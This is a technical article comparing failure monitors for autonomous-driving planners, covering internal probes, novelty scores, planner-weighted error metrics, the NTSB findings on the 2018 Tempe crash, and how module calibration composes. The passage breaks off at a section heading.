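The probe on the planning representation did much better, at 0.844. But a monitor without access to the network's internals did better still, using only the vehicle's own motion, the command and the planned path.

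In a more practical comparison, the auditors rejected the 20% of frames that each monitor scored as riskiest. The failure rate among the remaining frames fell from 31.4% to 20.0% with the planning representation and to 17.1% with the three outside signals. A perfect monitor would have reached about 14.2%, because more than 20% of the frames were failures.

### When perception is the task

Novelty was far more useful for LaneSegNet. Failure here means a large *Chamfer error*, which measures how far the points of a drawn lane lie from the nearest points of the true lane, and vice versa. Novelty in the bird's-eye view predicted this failure with an AUROC of 0.729. The best internal probe reached 0.780, and a monitor of the drawn lanes reached 0.825.

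The contrast probably reflects how many steps separate the bird's-eye-view grid from the output being evaluated. LaneSegNet draws its lanes from this grid, so an unusual grid can lead almost directly to a badly drawn lane. In VAD, an unusual grid leads to a measured planning failure only if it causes a perception error, the error changes the plan, and the changed plan departs from the human's path. Much of the effect can be lost across these steps. A score that weighted perception errors by their effect on the planner might be more closely related to planning failure, but a general novelty score treats all features alike.

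Failures can also start late in the pipeline, when nothing in the images is unusual. For example, if the human driver slows down to let someone merge and VAD does not, the endpoint counts that as a failure.

This comparison still covers only two networks, which differ in more than distance. Both tests used ordinary validation drives, so they don't show how novelty would perform after a severe shift, such as a first snowfall. LaneSegNet's endpoint also covers only lanes that the auditors could match to true ones, so it leaves out missed and invented lanes, which may be the more dangerous errors.

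### The place of the signal and the training of the monitor

The monitors in the VAD results differed in both position and training, so the results don't prove that signals improve towards the end of the network. The camera and bird's-eye scores were novelty scores, not trained on failures, while the planning probe was trained on labelled failures. Separating the two effects would require a trained probe on the bird's-eye view and a novelty score on the planning representation, and the audit's VAD results include neither.

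In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RiskMonitor, which predicts whether a path planned by a network like VAD will come within 1 metre of another road user. In a February 2026 version of the paper, they trained separate monitors on several stages of UniAD, another end-to-end planner. The monitor on the bird's-eye view had an AUROC of 0.799, and the one that combined planning and motion-forecasting features had 0.803.

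The planner and endpoint differ from the audit's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the near-tie suggests that much of the gap between 0.526 and 0.844 comes from training. UniAD's early stage contained plenty of information about collisions, which a general novelty score could have missed.

The position did matter somewhat for *average precision*, which averages a monitor's precision across levels of recall. The bird's-eye monitor scored 0.326 and the combined one 0.367, while a random alarm scores about the failure rate, here 0.08. When failures are rare, average precision reveals differences among the highest-risk frames that AUROC can hide.

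A signal from late in the system can also be poor. In the revised version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues trained five copies of UniAD's later stages and measured how much the endpoints of their planned paths varied. This disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.599 for collisions. They then calculated the share of copies in which the planned path came too close to a road user whose movement that copy predicted, which had an AUROC of 0.815. Both scores came from the same networks at the same point in the system, but the second measured something much closer to a collision. Two paths can end far apart and both be safe, as when a car could pass an obstacle on either side.

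### What access to the inside adds

If a probe predicts failure well, it does not follow that engineers should install it. They may already have the same information. What counts is the signal's *incremental value* over a baseline, meaning a monitor that uses what they already have:

incremental value = AUROC(baseline with the signal) − AUROC(baseline alone)

For VAD's planning representation, the difference is 0.890 − 0.900 = −0.010. Adding information can make a real monitor worse because it learns from limited data, and 512 extra inputs make it more likely to fit accidental patterns. An ideal monitor would never get worse, since it could ignore the added inputs.

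A difference of 0.010 could be due to chance, so the auditors calculated confidence intervals. Treating the 5,119 frames as independent would make the intervals too narrow, because the frames come from scenes about 20 seconds long and neighbouring frames look much alike. The auditors therefore used a *scene bootstrap*, which draws whole scenes at random, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size. Both monitors are evaluated on each new dataset, so an easy or difficult draw affects both. After many draws, the middle 95% of the differences between the monitors forms the interval.

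If the interval includes zero, the data don't show whether the signal helps. The auditors found no clear improvement from adding internal features in either network. For VAD, this held for every definition of failure on which they tried it. They also trained a second monitor to correct the first one's errors using internal features. It gave those features some weight, but the predictions again did not clearly improve.

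This makes sense for VAD because its final stage computes the path from the planning representation, so the path already contains much of the representation's information about the plan. The vehicle's motion adds context.

A different choice of baseline could have reversed the conclusion. The planning representation scored 0.844, higher than the path with the command (0.815) and the vehicle state with the command (0.753). An experimenter who tested only those two baselines would have reported that internal access was valuable. The planning representation lost only to the baseline that combined all the outside information.

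The audit used small monitors, and a more elaborate one might extract information that these did not. The wide interval around zero also leaves room for a modest benefit. Still, the audit shows that a representation's ability to predict failure is not enough to conclude that it provides new information.

### Turns, speed and the definition of failure

The 2-metre endpoint mixes two kinds of departure from the human's path. After three seconds, the planner was off by more than 1 metre along the direction of travel in 79.2% of the eligible frames, and to the side in 31.5%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed and timing.

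This probably helps explain why vehicle state is so useful. The same percentage error in speed produces a larger gap when the car is going fast. A monitor can learn that "failures" are more common at high speed without recognising any particular bad plan.

The auditors then defined failure by direction alone, counting a frame as failed if the planned heading in the final second differed from the human's by more than 10 degrees. The planning representation scored 0.910, the outside signals 0.922, and the two together 0.925. These scores are less impressive than they look, because the driving command alone, which contains nothing about the road or the traffic, scored 0.795.

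This happens because drives with turns fail more often than straight drives. Suppose 800 drives go straight and 16 of them fail, while 200 involve a turn and 80 of those fail. A monitor that raises an alarm at every turn has an AUROC of 0.85. It catches 83% of the failures and raises no alarm on 87% of the successes, but it cannot tell which turns will fail.

This is *confounding by driving regime*. The type of manoeuvre affects both the signal and the failure rate, so a signal that mostly detects manoeuvres appears to detect failures. Calculating the AUROC within each type of manoeuvre corrects for this. On strongly curved paths, where heading failures were most common, all the audited monitors performed close to chance.

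The same effect was milder for sideways error. The outside signals predicted sideways errors of more than 1 metre with an AUROC of 0.909 over all frames. The failure rate rose from 24.7% on nearly straight paths to 52.5% on strongly curved ones, where the best monitor's AUROC was only about 0.70.

A regime signal can still be useful. For example, it might justify slowing down before every turn. But the car already has the turn command, so a monitor that uses more resources than reading that command should at least identify which turns are dangerous.

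### A label that depends on the planned path

The comparison with the human's path has another problem. The label measures the distance between the planned path and the human's, and the best monitor reads the planned path, so it already has one of the two paths being compared. If VAD produces an odd-looking path, the monitor can learn that human drivers rarely take such paths. The audit describes the monitor's strong performance on these endpoints as unsurprising.

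They answered the objection with two endpoints that depend on information the outside monitor does not have access to. Under the first, a frame counts as a failure if the planned path brings the car within 1 metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, which happened in 12.78% of frames. Under the second, a frame counts as a failure if the planned path touches the edge of the road and the human's path does not, which happened in 15.26%.

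| Endpoint | Planning representation | Vehicle state, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 metre from a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Contact with the road's edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The outside monitor still did better for the road's edge, even though it had no map. It may have learned that fast or sharply curved plans tend to leave the road, which would again be partly an effect of driving regime.

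The clearance result is less encouraging for both the internal and outside monitors. The auditors built a monitor specifically to read VAD's 32 most confident road-user vectors, but it scored only 0.697. This is surprising because VAD's internal features describe the other road users, while the outside monitor receives no information about them. Either the features lack the necessary detail or the monitors failed to extract it.

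These endpoints reduce the circularity but don't remove it, because every label still depends on the planned path. They are also all *open-loop*, meaning that VAD proposes a path on a recorded drive but the car never follows it. Other drivers can't react to the plan, and the network never has to recover from its own mistakes. A path 3 metres from the human's might be safe, while a small error might grow over the next ten seconds. In a *closed-loop* test, the car carries out its plans in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next.

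### RiskMonitor and collisions

Xiong and colleagues report that internal signals are more useful than the audit results suggest. RiskMonitor takes the planning vector and a vector for each road user as input, and learns how these vectors relate. They tested it on VAD, UniAD and two other planners, GenAD and SparseDrive. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of the frames were failures.

Its most important competitor was a simple rule that raises an alarm if the planned path comes too close to where the planner forecasts any other road user will be. The rule requires no training or internal vectors.

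On three planners, the version of RiskMonitor that used only internal vectors clearly beat the rule on AUROC, by 0.098 to 0.134. On UniAD, the difference was 0.038, with an interval from −0.026 to 0.100. Average precision did not clearly differ on any of the four planners. The rule was more precise for the collisions it found, but it gave roughly half of the collisions a score of zero and could not rank the rest.

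In the February version of the paper, the rule had an AUROC of 0.54 on UniAD, against 0.80 for RiskMonitor. In the revision, the rule reaches about 0.79, so most of RiskMonitor's apparent advantage on this planner came from a weak baseline. The revision works out each planner's conventions for positions and times, and checks that the rule reproduces every label when it receives the true future positions, which probably accounts for much of the change.

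The researchers then gave RiskMonitor explicit geometry, such as the predicted distance between the car and each road user at half-second intervals. The AUROC rose to between 0.903 and 0.908, and average precision improved clearly on all four planners. On UniAD, geometry alone accounted for a gain of 0.172 in average precision.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that internal vectors and geometry are complementary, but their experiment shows only that geometry adds to the vectors. They did not train a monitor on geometry alone, which they would need to do to find out what the vectors add to geometry. The audit tested this and found no clear gain, though its outside monitor had no forecasts of other road users. The two results are therefore compatible.

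The best case for internal access comes from objects that the planner failed to detect, which were involved in 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions. A rule cannot check the distance to a bus that is missing from the planner's output. The vector-only RiskMonitor still ranked these collisions as riskier than normal driving with an AUROC of 0.818 to 0.893, so the vectors seem to contain some information about objects that the output omits. In speech recognition, the encoder likewise contained evidence of missing words.

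In practice, the traces may be too faint to detect. With the alarm threshold set to flag 10% of harmless frames, the vector-only monitor caught 51.7% of these collisions on SparseDrive but only 12.5% on UniAD. UniAD passes later stages only the road users it tracks, so they receive little information about the ones it missed. The study also did not compare frames within one driving regime, so heavy traffic could be raising both the score and the number of missed objects.

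False alarms are also a serious obstacle. At one false alarm every two minutes, the version with geometry detects between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes. Detecting 71% to 84% requires allowing one every 30 seconds. The validation drives total only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure the monitor's performance at one false alarm per hour.

The closed-loop test is more encouraging. Xiong and colleagues connected the monitors to UniAD in a simulator of dangerous situations and made the car brake to a stop at the first alarm. The car collided in 63.9% of runs without a monitor, 33.3% with the simple rule, 26.5% with the monitor that used internal vectors, and 23.7% with the one that used both vectors and geometry.

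When another vehicle approached head-on, the collision rate was lowest with internal vectors alone, at 43.6%, compared with 55.6% with geometry added and 81.6% with the rule. An early alarm is especially valuable here because both vehicles are closing the gap. But every run in this simulator contains a threat, so unnecessary braking has almost no downside, and a car that brakes readily will look safe there even though it might be unusable on an ordinary road.

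### REDOUBT and rare traffic situations

*REDOUBT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a novelty score with a prediction of unsafe plans. The paper tests four planners that take a description of the road users and the map as input, rather than camera images. The novelty score is computed from the planner's internal encoding of the scene and measures how unusual the traffic situation is.

The score separated unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones well, with average AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers sorted the dataset's labelled types of traffic situation by how common they were, trained the planners on the more common half, and treated the rest as out-of-distribution. The test therefore measures whether the score detects rare situations, not whether the planner fails in them.

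The other part of REDOUBT is closer to the endpoint. It learns from a penalty for planned paths that come too close to an obstacle. The method covers the car with circles of radius R and measures the distance d from each circle's centre to the nearest obstacle. When d is smaller than R, the penalty is

exp(R − d) − 1

and otherwise it is zero. A similar penalty, R − d, applies to the edge of the drivable area. These penalties stand in for real failures, which are scarce in the training data.

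In closed-loop simulation with other vehicles that reacted to the car, the resulting scores predicted at-fault collisions by the car with an average AUROC of 0.757, and departures from the drivable area with an average of 0.795. A score based only on the planner's confidence reached 0.657 and 0.671, respectively. This is better evidence that internal signals can predict failure than the novelty result is, because the car carried out its plans.

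The complete REDOUBT system detected 90.5% of "potentially unsafe" scenes, but this figure is harder to interpret because the category includes every unfamiliar scene, even if the planner drove through it without a violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation contributed 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, while familiar scenes with a violation contributed only 1.2.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar scene is hazardous even when nothing goes wrong. That is a reasonable basis for choosing scenes to add to the training data, one of their intended uses. For an emergency brake, however, these successful drives are benign shifts, and stopping for them would be a mistake. The 90.5% is recall, and the paper does not report the corresponding precision.

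The researchers raised the average AUROC for collisions from 0.721 to 0.757 by adding the planner's confidence in its candidate paths to the internal risk prediction. They did not compare the internal signal with a monitor that used vehicle state and the planned path. VAD's planning representation had added no measurable improvement to that combination.

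## Perception and prediction errors that change what a car does

The stages of an end-to-end planner pass each other long vectors, so it is hard to tell how changing one number will affect the car. The modules of the older *modular stack* pass data that a person can read, such as the detector's list of objects. A *predictor* between the detector and the planner forecasts how each object will move over the next few seconds. An engineer can shift one object by a metre, rerun the planner and see whether the path changes.

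### A one-metre error in two places

Suppose a car 2 metres wide is driving straight ahead, and its detector misplaces two objects by 1 metre each. One is a parked car 10 metres behind. The other is a pedestrian ahead, standing 1 metre from the line the car's centre will follow. The detector places her 2 metres from that line, which would leave a gap of 1 metre, so the planner keeps going. There is actually no gap, and the car hits her.

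The *planner-weighted error* expresses the difference between the two mistakes:

planner-weighted error = cost of the plan made from the detector's output − cost of the plan made from the true positions

Both costs apply to the true scene. Suppose hitting a person has a cost of 100 and braking has a cost of 5. The error about the pedestrian is then 100 − 5 = 95. The error about the parked car is 0 because the planner chooses the same path either way. The direction of an error also matters. If the pedestrian stood safely at 2 metres and the detector put her at 1 metre, the car would brake unnecessarily, at a cost of 5. The error about the parked car would matter if the driver wanted to reverse.

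*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that standard detection scores treat all these errors alike. The paper's formula needs the true positions, which a moving car doesn't have, so a monitor has to approximate the formula's result.

### An alarm based on the planner's cost

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) developed an early approximation in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*. They wanted an alarm for wrong forecasts that harm the plan. The alarm should sound if a car that was forecast to stay in its lane turns into the automated car's path, but not if it turns away, even though the forecast was just as wrong.

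Their monitor works in four steps:

1. The predictor draws M possible futures for each nearby road user.
2. For each moment in those futures, the monitor computes the planner's cost and sorts the M results from lowest to highest.
3. When that moment arrives, the monitor computes the cost again from the positions that the car now perceives.
4. If this observed cost is at least as high as number M − n in the sorted list, the monitor raises an alarm and identifies the road user responsible.

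The planner already minimises this cost, which combines time to collision, distance to other road users, progress, comfort and a few other terms. The monitor reuses the planner's calculations and adds less than 0.1 milliseconds.

The threshold comes with bounds on the probabilities of false alarms and missed anomalies. An observed cost is defined as anomalous if it belongs in the top 5% of the predicted distribution. With M = 59 and n = 0, the alarm sounds only if the observed cost is at least as high as all 59 samples. If the cost is not anomalous, a false alarm requires that none of the 59 samples fell in the top 5%, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The corresponding bound on missed anomalies is about 95%, too high to be useful. The two bounds always add up to 100%, so the theory can guarantee few false alarms or few misses, but not both.

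Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 260 simulated driving scenarios, split into 2,568 short periods. They labelled each period from plots of the forecast and actual movements, without seeing the costs, and found a harmful forecast error in only 3.5% of them.

| Monitor | What it compares | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Farid and colleagues' alarm | Observed cost with predicted costs | 0.946 |
| Two earlier tests for changes in cost | Observed cost with predicted costs | 0.932 and 0.912 |
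| Time to collision | Current positions and speeds | 0.864 |
| Worst-case analysis | Whether a hostile driver could force a collision | 0.862 |
| Likelihood | Actual movement with the forecast | 0.693 |

The likelihood monitor measures how improbable the actual movement was under the forecast, so it signals only prediction error. It did far worse than every monitor that accounted for danger to the car. The choice of statistical rule mattered less, since all three cost-based monitors scored above 0.9. Even time to collision, which needs no forecast, did well.

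At its best setting, the new alarm missed 7.9% of the harmful errors and sounded in 8.4% of the harmless periods. Because harmful errors were rare, false alarms still outnumbered correct ones, roughly 208 to 83. The likelihood monitor would have produced about 1,100 false alarms.

The guarantee held only in part, as a version designed to miss at most 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of the errors that people had labelled harmful. People evidently used a different threshold for harm, because the best setting counted about the top 35% of predicted costs as anomalous.

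The labels also describe harmful forecasts rather than collisions. The alarm gives little warning, because the observed cost rises only once the other driver starts the dangerous movement.

### Regret in simulated drives

With hindsight, engineers can compute something close to the planner-weighted error. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy, 2024) uses *regret*, the difference in reward between the best action the car could have taken, given what other road users did, and the action it took. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that parked cars will turn but the car still drives on as it should, regret is zero. If it wrongly forecasts that a stranded truck will pull away and the car hits the truck, regret is high.

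The experiment used 96 simulated 20-second scenarios, run in closed loop. Retraining the predictor on only the high-regret data, 23% of the total, worked about as well as retraining it on all the data. This suggests that most of the useful information was in the minority of errors that had changed the car's behaviour.

Rewards are hard to compare between situations. The collision with the truck had a regret of 11.4, slightly lower than the 11.7 for an aggressive swerve at an intersection. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert rewards into probabilities, making each action's probability proportional to exp(reward), and take the difference between the probabilities instead. The collision then scores 0.56 and the swerve 0.34, which better fits the intuition that the collision is worse.

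The reason for the new order is less satisfying. A reward gap of 11 makes the chosen action's probability almost zero in both cases, so the score is almost equal to the probability of the best action. The score therefore measures how clearly that action stood out from the alternatives, not how bad the outcome was.

### How much input error a system tolerates

*System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examines which errors a whole system can tolerate. It covers a driving system with a predictor, a planner and a controller, and a Boeing system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway. In the Boeing system, a detector finds possible objects in the aircraft's camera images, and a tracker decides which of them are real.

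One of their two analyses searches for every input error ε that the system can tolerate:

S = { ε : average cost with error ε < c }

Here c is a limit the designer chooses. The larger the set S, the more robust the system. Each test of one ε takes many runs, so the researchers tested a few dozen values at most and fitted a statistical model to estimate the rest. They counted an error as tolerable only if the model predicted with at least 90% confidence that the cost would stay under the limit.

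For the driving system, they altered the last recorded acceleration and steering of the nearest vehicle, which misled the predictor. They compared three kinds of planner. The first ignored the predictor's uncertainty. When uncertainty was high, the second kept further away from the other vehicle, and the third gave priority to staying in its lane. As the uncertainty signal, they tried both the spread of the most likely forecast and the predictor's uncertainty about which manoeuvre the other vehicle would choose.

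| Planner and signal | Errors tolerated, judged by overall driving | Errors tolerated, judged by distance to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 9.2% | 3.6% |
| Keeps away, spread of forecast | 0% | 3.6% |
| Keeps away, doubt about manoeuvre | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Keeps to its lane, either signal | 100% | 0% |

The percentages depend on the chosen limits. In the last row, the lane-keeping planner tolerated every tested error under one failure endpoint and none under another. An engineer therefore needs to specify the endpoint before asking whether an uncertainty signal makes the car more robust.

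Deglurkar and colleagues tested the runway system by making its images brighter or darker. The tracker that didn't use the detector's confidence kept its rate of missed objects acceptable over 92.7% of the tested range, compared with 21.8% to 82.3% for the three trackers that did. The three did better on the accuracy of an object's position, which the simpler tracker kept acceptable over none of the range. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that when the detector misses objects altogether, even a tracker that uses confidence can do little to recover.

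### What an uncertainty signal has to satisfy

The other analysis starts from a requirement on the whole system, that the probability of a cost above c must stay below α. It splits this probability by situation z and by l, which describes how a module's uncertainty relates to its error:

Σ P(cost > c | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z) < α

The sum runs over all combinations of l and z. The first factor describes the later modules, and engineers can measure it by running them. The last factor is the frequency of each situation. The remaining factor, P(l | z), comes from the module under study, so the inequality is a requirement on that module's uncertainty signal.

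Suppose, as an invented example, that a tracker fails 2% of the time when the detector's confidence is well calibrated and 30% of the time when it is badly calibrated, and that the overall limit is 5%. If q is the share of badly calibrated cases, then 0.02(1 − q) + 0.30q must stay below 0.05, so q can be at most about 11%. With a better tracker that fails only 10% of the time in the bad cases, q can be as high as about 37%. The same detector could therefore be acceptable with the second tracker but not with the first.

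In the runway system, the simplest tracker used each confidence score unadjusted, and its errors rose sharply as the detector's calibration worsened. Two other trackers used the average and variation of recent scores, and their errors rose much less. Testing the detector's calibration alone would not have revealed this difference between the trackers.

In the driving system, Deglurkar and colleagues held each forecast fixed and set the uncertainty value by hand, from 0 to 1. Higher values made the planner that keeps its distance safer but worse at driving overall. The lane-keeping planner generally did best at about 0.5. The effect of a module's uncertainty value on system risk therefore depends on the planner.

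Both analyses are open-loop, and they vary one module's error at a time, although errors in different modules can depend on each other.

### Better forecasts and similar plans

A large improvement in an upstream module can make little difference, as a comparison by the University of Toronto and the Toyota Research Institute shows. In *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Ivanovic, Itkina and colleagues (2024) gave one planner forecasts from two predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU. They share a basic design, but HAICU also receives the detector's class probabilities, such as 60% car and 40% cyclist. The planner accounts for the forecasts' uncertainty.

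HAICU's forecasts were clearly better. The average error of the best of five sampled forecasts fell from 1.11 to 0.96 metres, and HAICU gave the true movements higher probability. Yet the average gap between the planned path and the human driver's path barely changed, from 0.454 to 0.449 metres, and the closest distance to another vehicle rose by only 2 centimetres. Only the length of the path improved noticeably. In one scene, Trajectron++ confidently forecast that a turning vehicle would go straight, and the car's plan was still almost the same.

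Ivanovic and colleagues explain that the bad forecasts mostly concerned vehicles that posed no danger. Both predictors were equally accurate at the first time step, and later updates corrected errors further into the future before they mattered. They conclude that a planner can be robust to miscalibrated forecasts, especially if that first step is accurate.

However, the test made planning easy. It gave the car the human driver's true destination and reset the car to its recorded position at every step. The nearest vehicle was typically more than 8 metres away, so the car had little to avoid.

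A follow-up by much of the same group, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result in closed-loop simulation, where the other vehicles reacted to the car. With 3-second forecasts, the overall driving score was 0.72 with HAICU and 0.64 with Trajectron++, a difference within the margin of error. With 8-second forecasts, it was 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++.

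Closed-loop driving may have exposed errors that the earlier test kept resetting, but the planner and dataset also changed, so the cause is uncertain. The new dataset had no class probabilities, so HAICU won without the extra input that distinguishes it.

Shah and colleagues credit better calibration, but their own measure of calibration error doesn't support this. The error was 0.13 for both predictors at 8 seconds and slightly worse for HAICU at 3 seconds. HAICU did assign higher probability to the true movements, but a forecast that is merely sharper in the right places would do the same. A baseline that assumed constant speed and direction assigned extremely low probability to the true movements, but it scored 0.72 at 8 seconds, well above Trajectron++.

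They also scaled the uncertainty of the forecasts directly. HAICU scored 0.73 with its original covariances (the squared spread of its forecasts), 0.77 when they were cut to a third, and 0.64 when they were multiplied by five. Smaller covariances let the car make more progress but left it less time before a possible collision. For Trajectron++, no scaling brought the score above 0.58; correcting the size of the uncertainty can't help much if the forecast points in the wrong direction.

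### Acting only on uncertainty that could change the plan

More recent work builds the planner into the monitor. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a car that can query a large vision-language model in the cloud. Each query takes time, so the car should send one only when the answer might improve its plan. The paper's system, SIGMA, constructs several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each and estimates how much knowing which version is true would lower the planning cost. The paper calls this estimate the *expected planning gain*.

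Suppose a detector gives an object in the car's lane an 80% probability of being a plastic bag and a 20% probability of being a rock. The penalty is 0 for driving over a bag, 100 for driving over a rock, and 10 for going around either one. Without more information, the best choice is to go around, with a penalty of 10. If the car knew what the object was, it would go around only for a rock, and the average penalty would fall by 8, to 2. If the object were in a lane the car won't use, knowing what it was wouldn't reduce the penalty at all, even though the detector would be just as uncertain.

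In a driving simulator, SIGMA halved unnecessary requests compared with making requests at fixed intervals. It raised the success rate by more than 6% and cut travel time by up to 26.2% in scenes with moving obstacles. These gains show that selective requests work, but fixed intervals are a weak baseline. A comparison with a car that makes a request whenever its detector is uncertain would be more informative.

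The benefit of better perception also depends on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested two planners in closed loop with the output of three detectors, each before and after an improvement. PDM-Closed succeeded more often with all three improved detectors, mainly because it had fewer collisions, while Diffusion Planner benefited from only two. When given the true objects in the cameras' view, PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of the tests and Diffusion Planner in 56.8%. Diffusion Planner therefore failed in 43.2% of the tests without any detection errors, and a monitor of detection errors could not have predicted those failures.

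Closed-loop tests can produce misleading failures. *AETHER* (2026) compared simulated traffic that replays recorded movements with traffic that reacts to the car. Under replay, 39% to 47% of runs ended in a collision, mostly because recorded vehicles drove into a car that had left its original path. Reactive traffic cut such collisions from 195 to 9 in 656 paired runs, while collisions that were the planner's fault did not change significantly. A monitor trained to predict every collision under replay would mostly learn to detect when the car leaves its recorded path. *Beyond the Benchmark* also used replayed traffic but reduced this problem by counting only collisions that were the car's fault.

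### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

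The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No forecast; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
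| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a warning sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |

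The changing labels caused harm by disrupting path prediction. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to forecast its path. It then treated the object as stationary or gave it a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. The system therefore kept discarding sensor evidence that a person was moving steadily across the road.

Uber's engineers deliberately delayed braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when this wait began. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision entirely. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before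 impact.

The NTSB identified the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, so the module errors are one part of the explanation.

### What a monitor on each module could have shown

The NTSB didn't test any monitors, so we have to infer the answer from its timeline. A monitor that counted label changes would have registered at least four by 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision. At that speed, stopping within the system's own braking limits takes roughly 42 metres. An automatic response at that moment could therefore have stopped the car without triggering the one-second wait.

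A monitor on the predictor could have compared each forecast with the next observed position. The object kept moving sideways while the predictor forecast that it would stay still or follow the lane. But the monitor would have needed its own record of past positions, because the predictor's record became useless each time the object's label changed.

Signals nearer to the planner would probably have come later. An alarm like the one from Farid and colleagues goes off when the observed cost exceeds the predicted cost, and the cost would have stayed low while the pedestrian was still in the next lane. The alarm might have gone off at about 1.5 seconds, too late for the car to stop completely.

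*MoDitector* (2025), a method for finding module errors in simulated drives, evaluates the planner by whether its path hits the objects that earlier modules detected. Uber's planner was working properly by a similar standard until 1.2 seconds before impact, because its path avoided the forecast position of every object.

In Tempe, the upstream signal was early and informative, but it didn't help because no later module used it as a sign of danger. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

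A label-change monitor might have raised many false alarms, since distant objects may change labels constantly when there is no danger. The actual number is unknown, but Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so its engineers probably had enough recordings to measure it.

### The planner's blind spots

Weighting errors by their effect on the planner removes many false alarms, but it depends on what the planner takes into account. Nakamura and colleagues explicitly assume that the planner is optimal for its reward. If the reward omits a danger, or the planner ignores some road users, errors about them get a weight of zero. In Tempe, a check on whether the pedestrian's uncertain label affected the plan might have found no effect for several seconds, because every forecast placed her outside the car's path.

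*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that driving datasets consist mostly of ordinary straight driving, where the car's own motion is often enough for a high closed-loop score. A planner can therefore score well while largely ignoring other vehicles, and a monitor built on that planner would ignore them too.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* proposes weighting each perception error by the effort needed to avoid a collision, a physical standard that doesn't depend on a particular planner. Missing a pedestrian ahead would then count heavily even if the current planner had no suitable response. This works in tests where objects' true positions are known, but a car on the road can't measure the effort needed to avoid something it hasn't detected.

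Some evidence also suggests that the cost function need not match the planner exactly. Farid and colleagues applied their alarm to recordings of human drivers, whose true cost functions are unknown, using a cost based only on time to collision and distance to others. The alarm flagged about 6% of cases, against 58.5% for the likelihood monitor. This shows that a generic cost can keep false alarms low, but the drives contained no collisions, so they don't show whether it catches real failures.

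A separate safety system avoids the dependence more thoroughly. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real benefit might have been smaller.

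## Two calibrated estimators that give a miscalibrated forecast

The tests of modular driving systems changed one module's error at a time, but in a working robot several modules are wrong at once, and their errors can be related. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) gives a small example in which two modules' uncertainty estimates are each well calibrated, yet the forecast built from them is badly calibrated.

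### The term that neither module can report

One module estimates an obstacle's position and another its speed. To forecast where the obstacle will be in H seconds, the system adds H times the speed to the position. If the position estimate is off by e and the speed estimate by u, the forecast is off by e + Hu.

Squaring this error gives e² + H²u² + 2Heu. If both errors average zero, the average of the squared error is the variance:

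forecast variance = σₚ² + H²σᵥ² + 2Hρσₚσᵥ

Here σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of the position and speed errors, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which lies between −1 and 1. When the position estimate is too far forward, the speed estimate tends to be too high if ρ is positive and too low if ρ is negative.

Each module can calculate its standard deviation from its own errors, but the correlation ρ depends on how the two modules' errors pair up. Suppose the position estimate is always wrong by 1 metre and the speed estimate by 1 metre per second, each too high half of the time and too low the other half. A one-second forecast of position is then off by 2 metres every time if the two errors always have the same sign, and exact if they always have opposite signs. Each module reports the same standard deviation in both cases.

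Baral states this as a general proposition. If the errors of two calibrated modules could be paired in two ways that lead to different distributions of the final result, no rule that uses only the modules' separate reports can be calibrated for both pairings. The rule receives the same reports in both cases, so it returns the same distribution, which can't equal two different ones. This argument doesn't require bell-shaped errors.

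### Identical reports, different coverage

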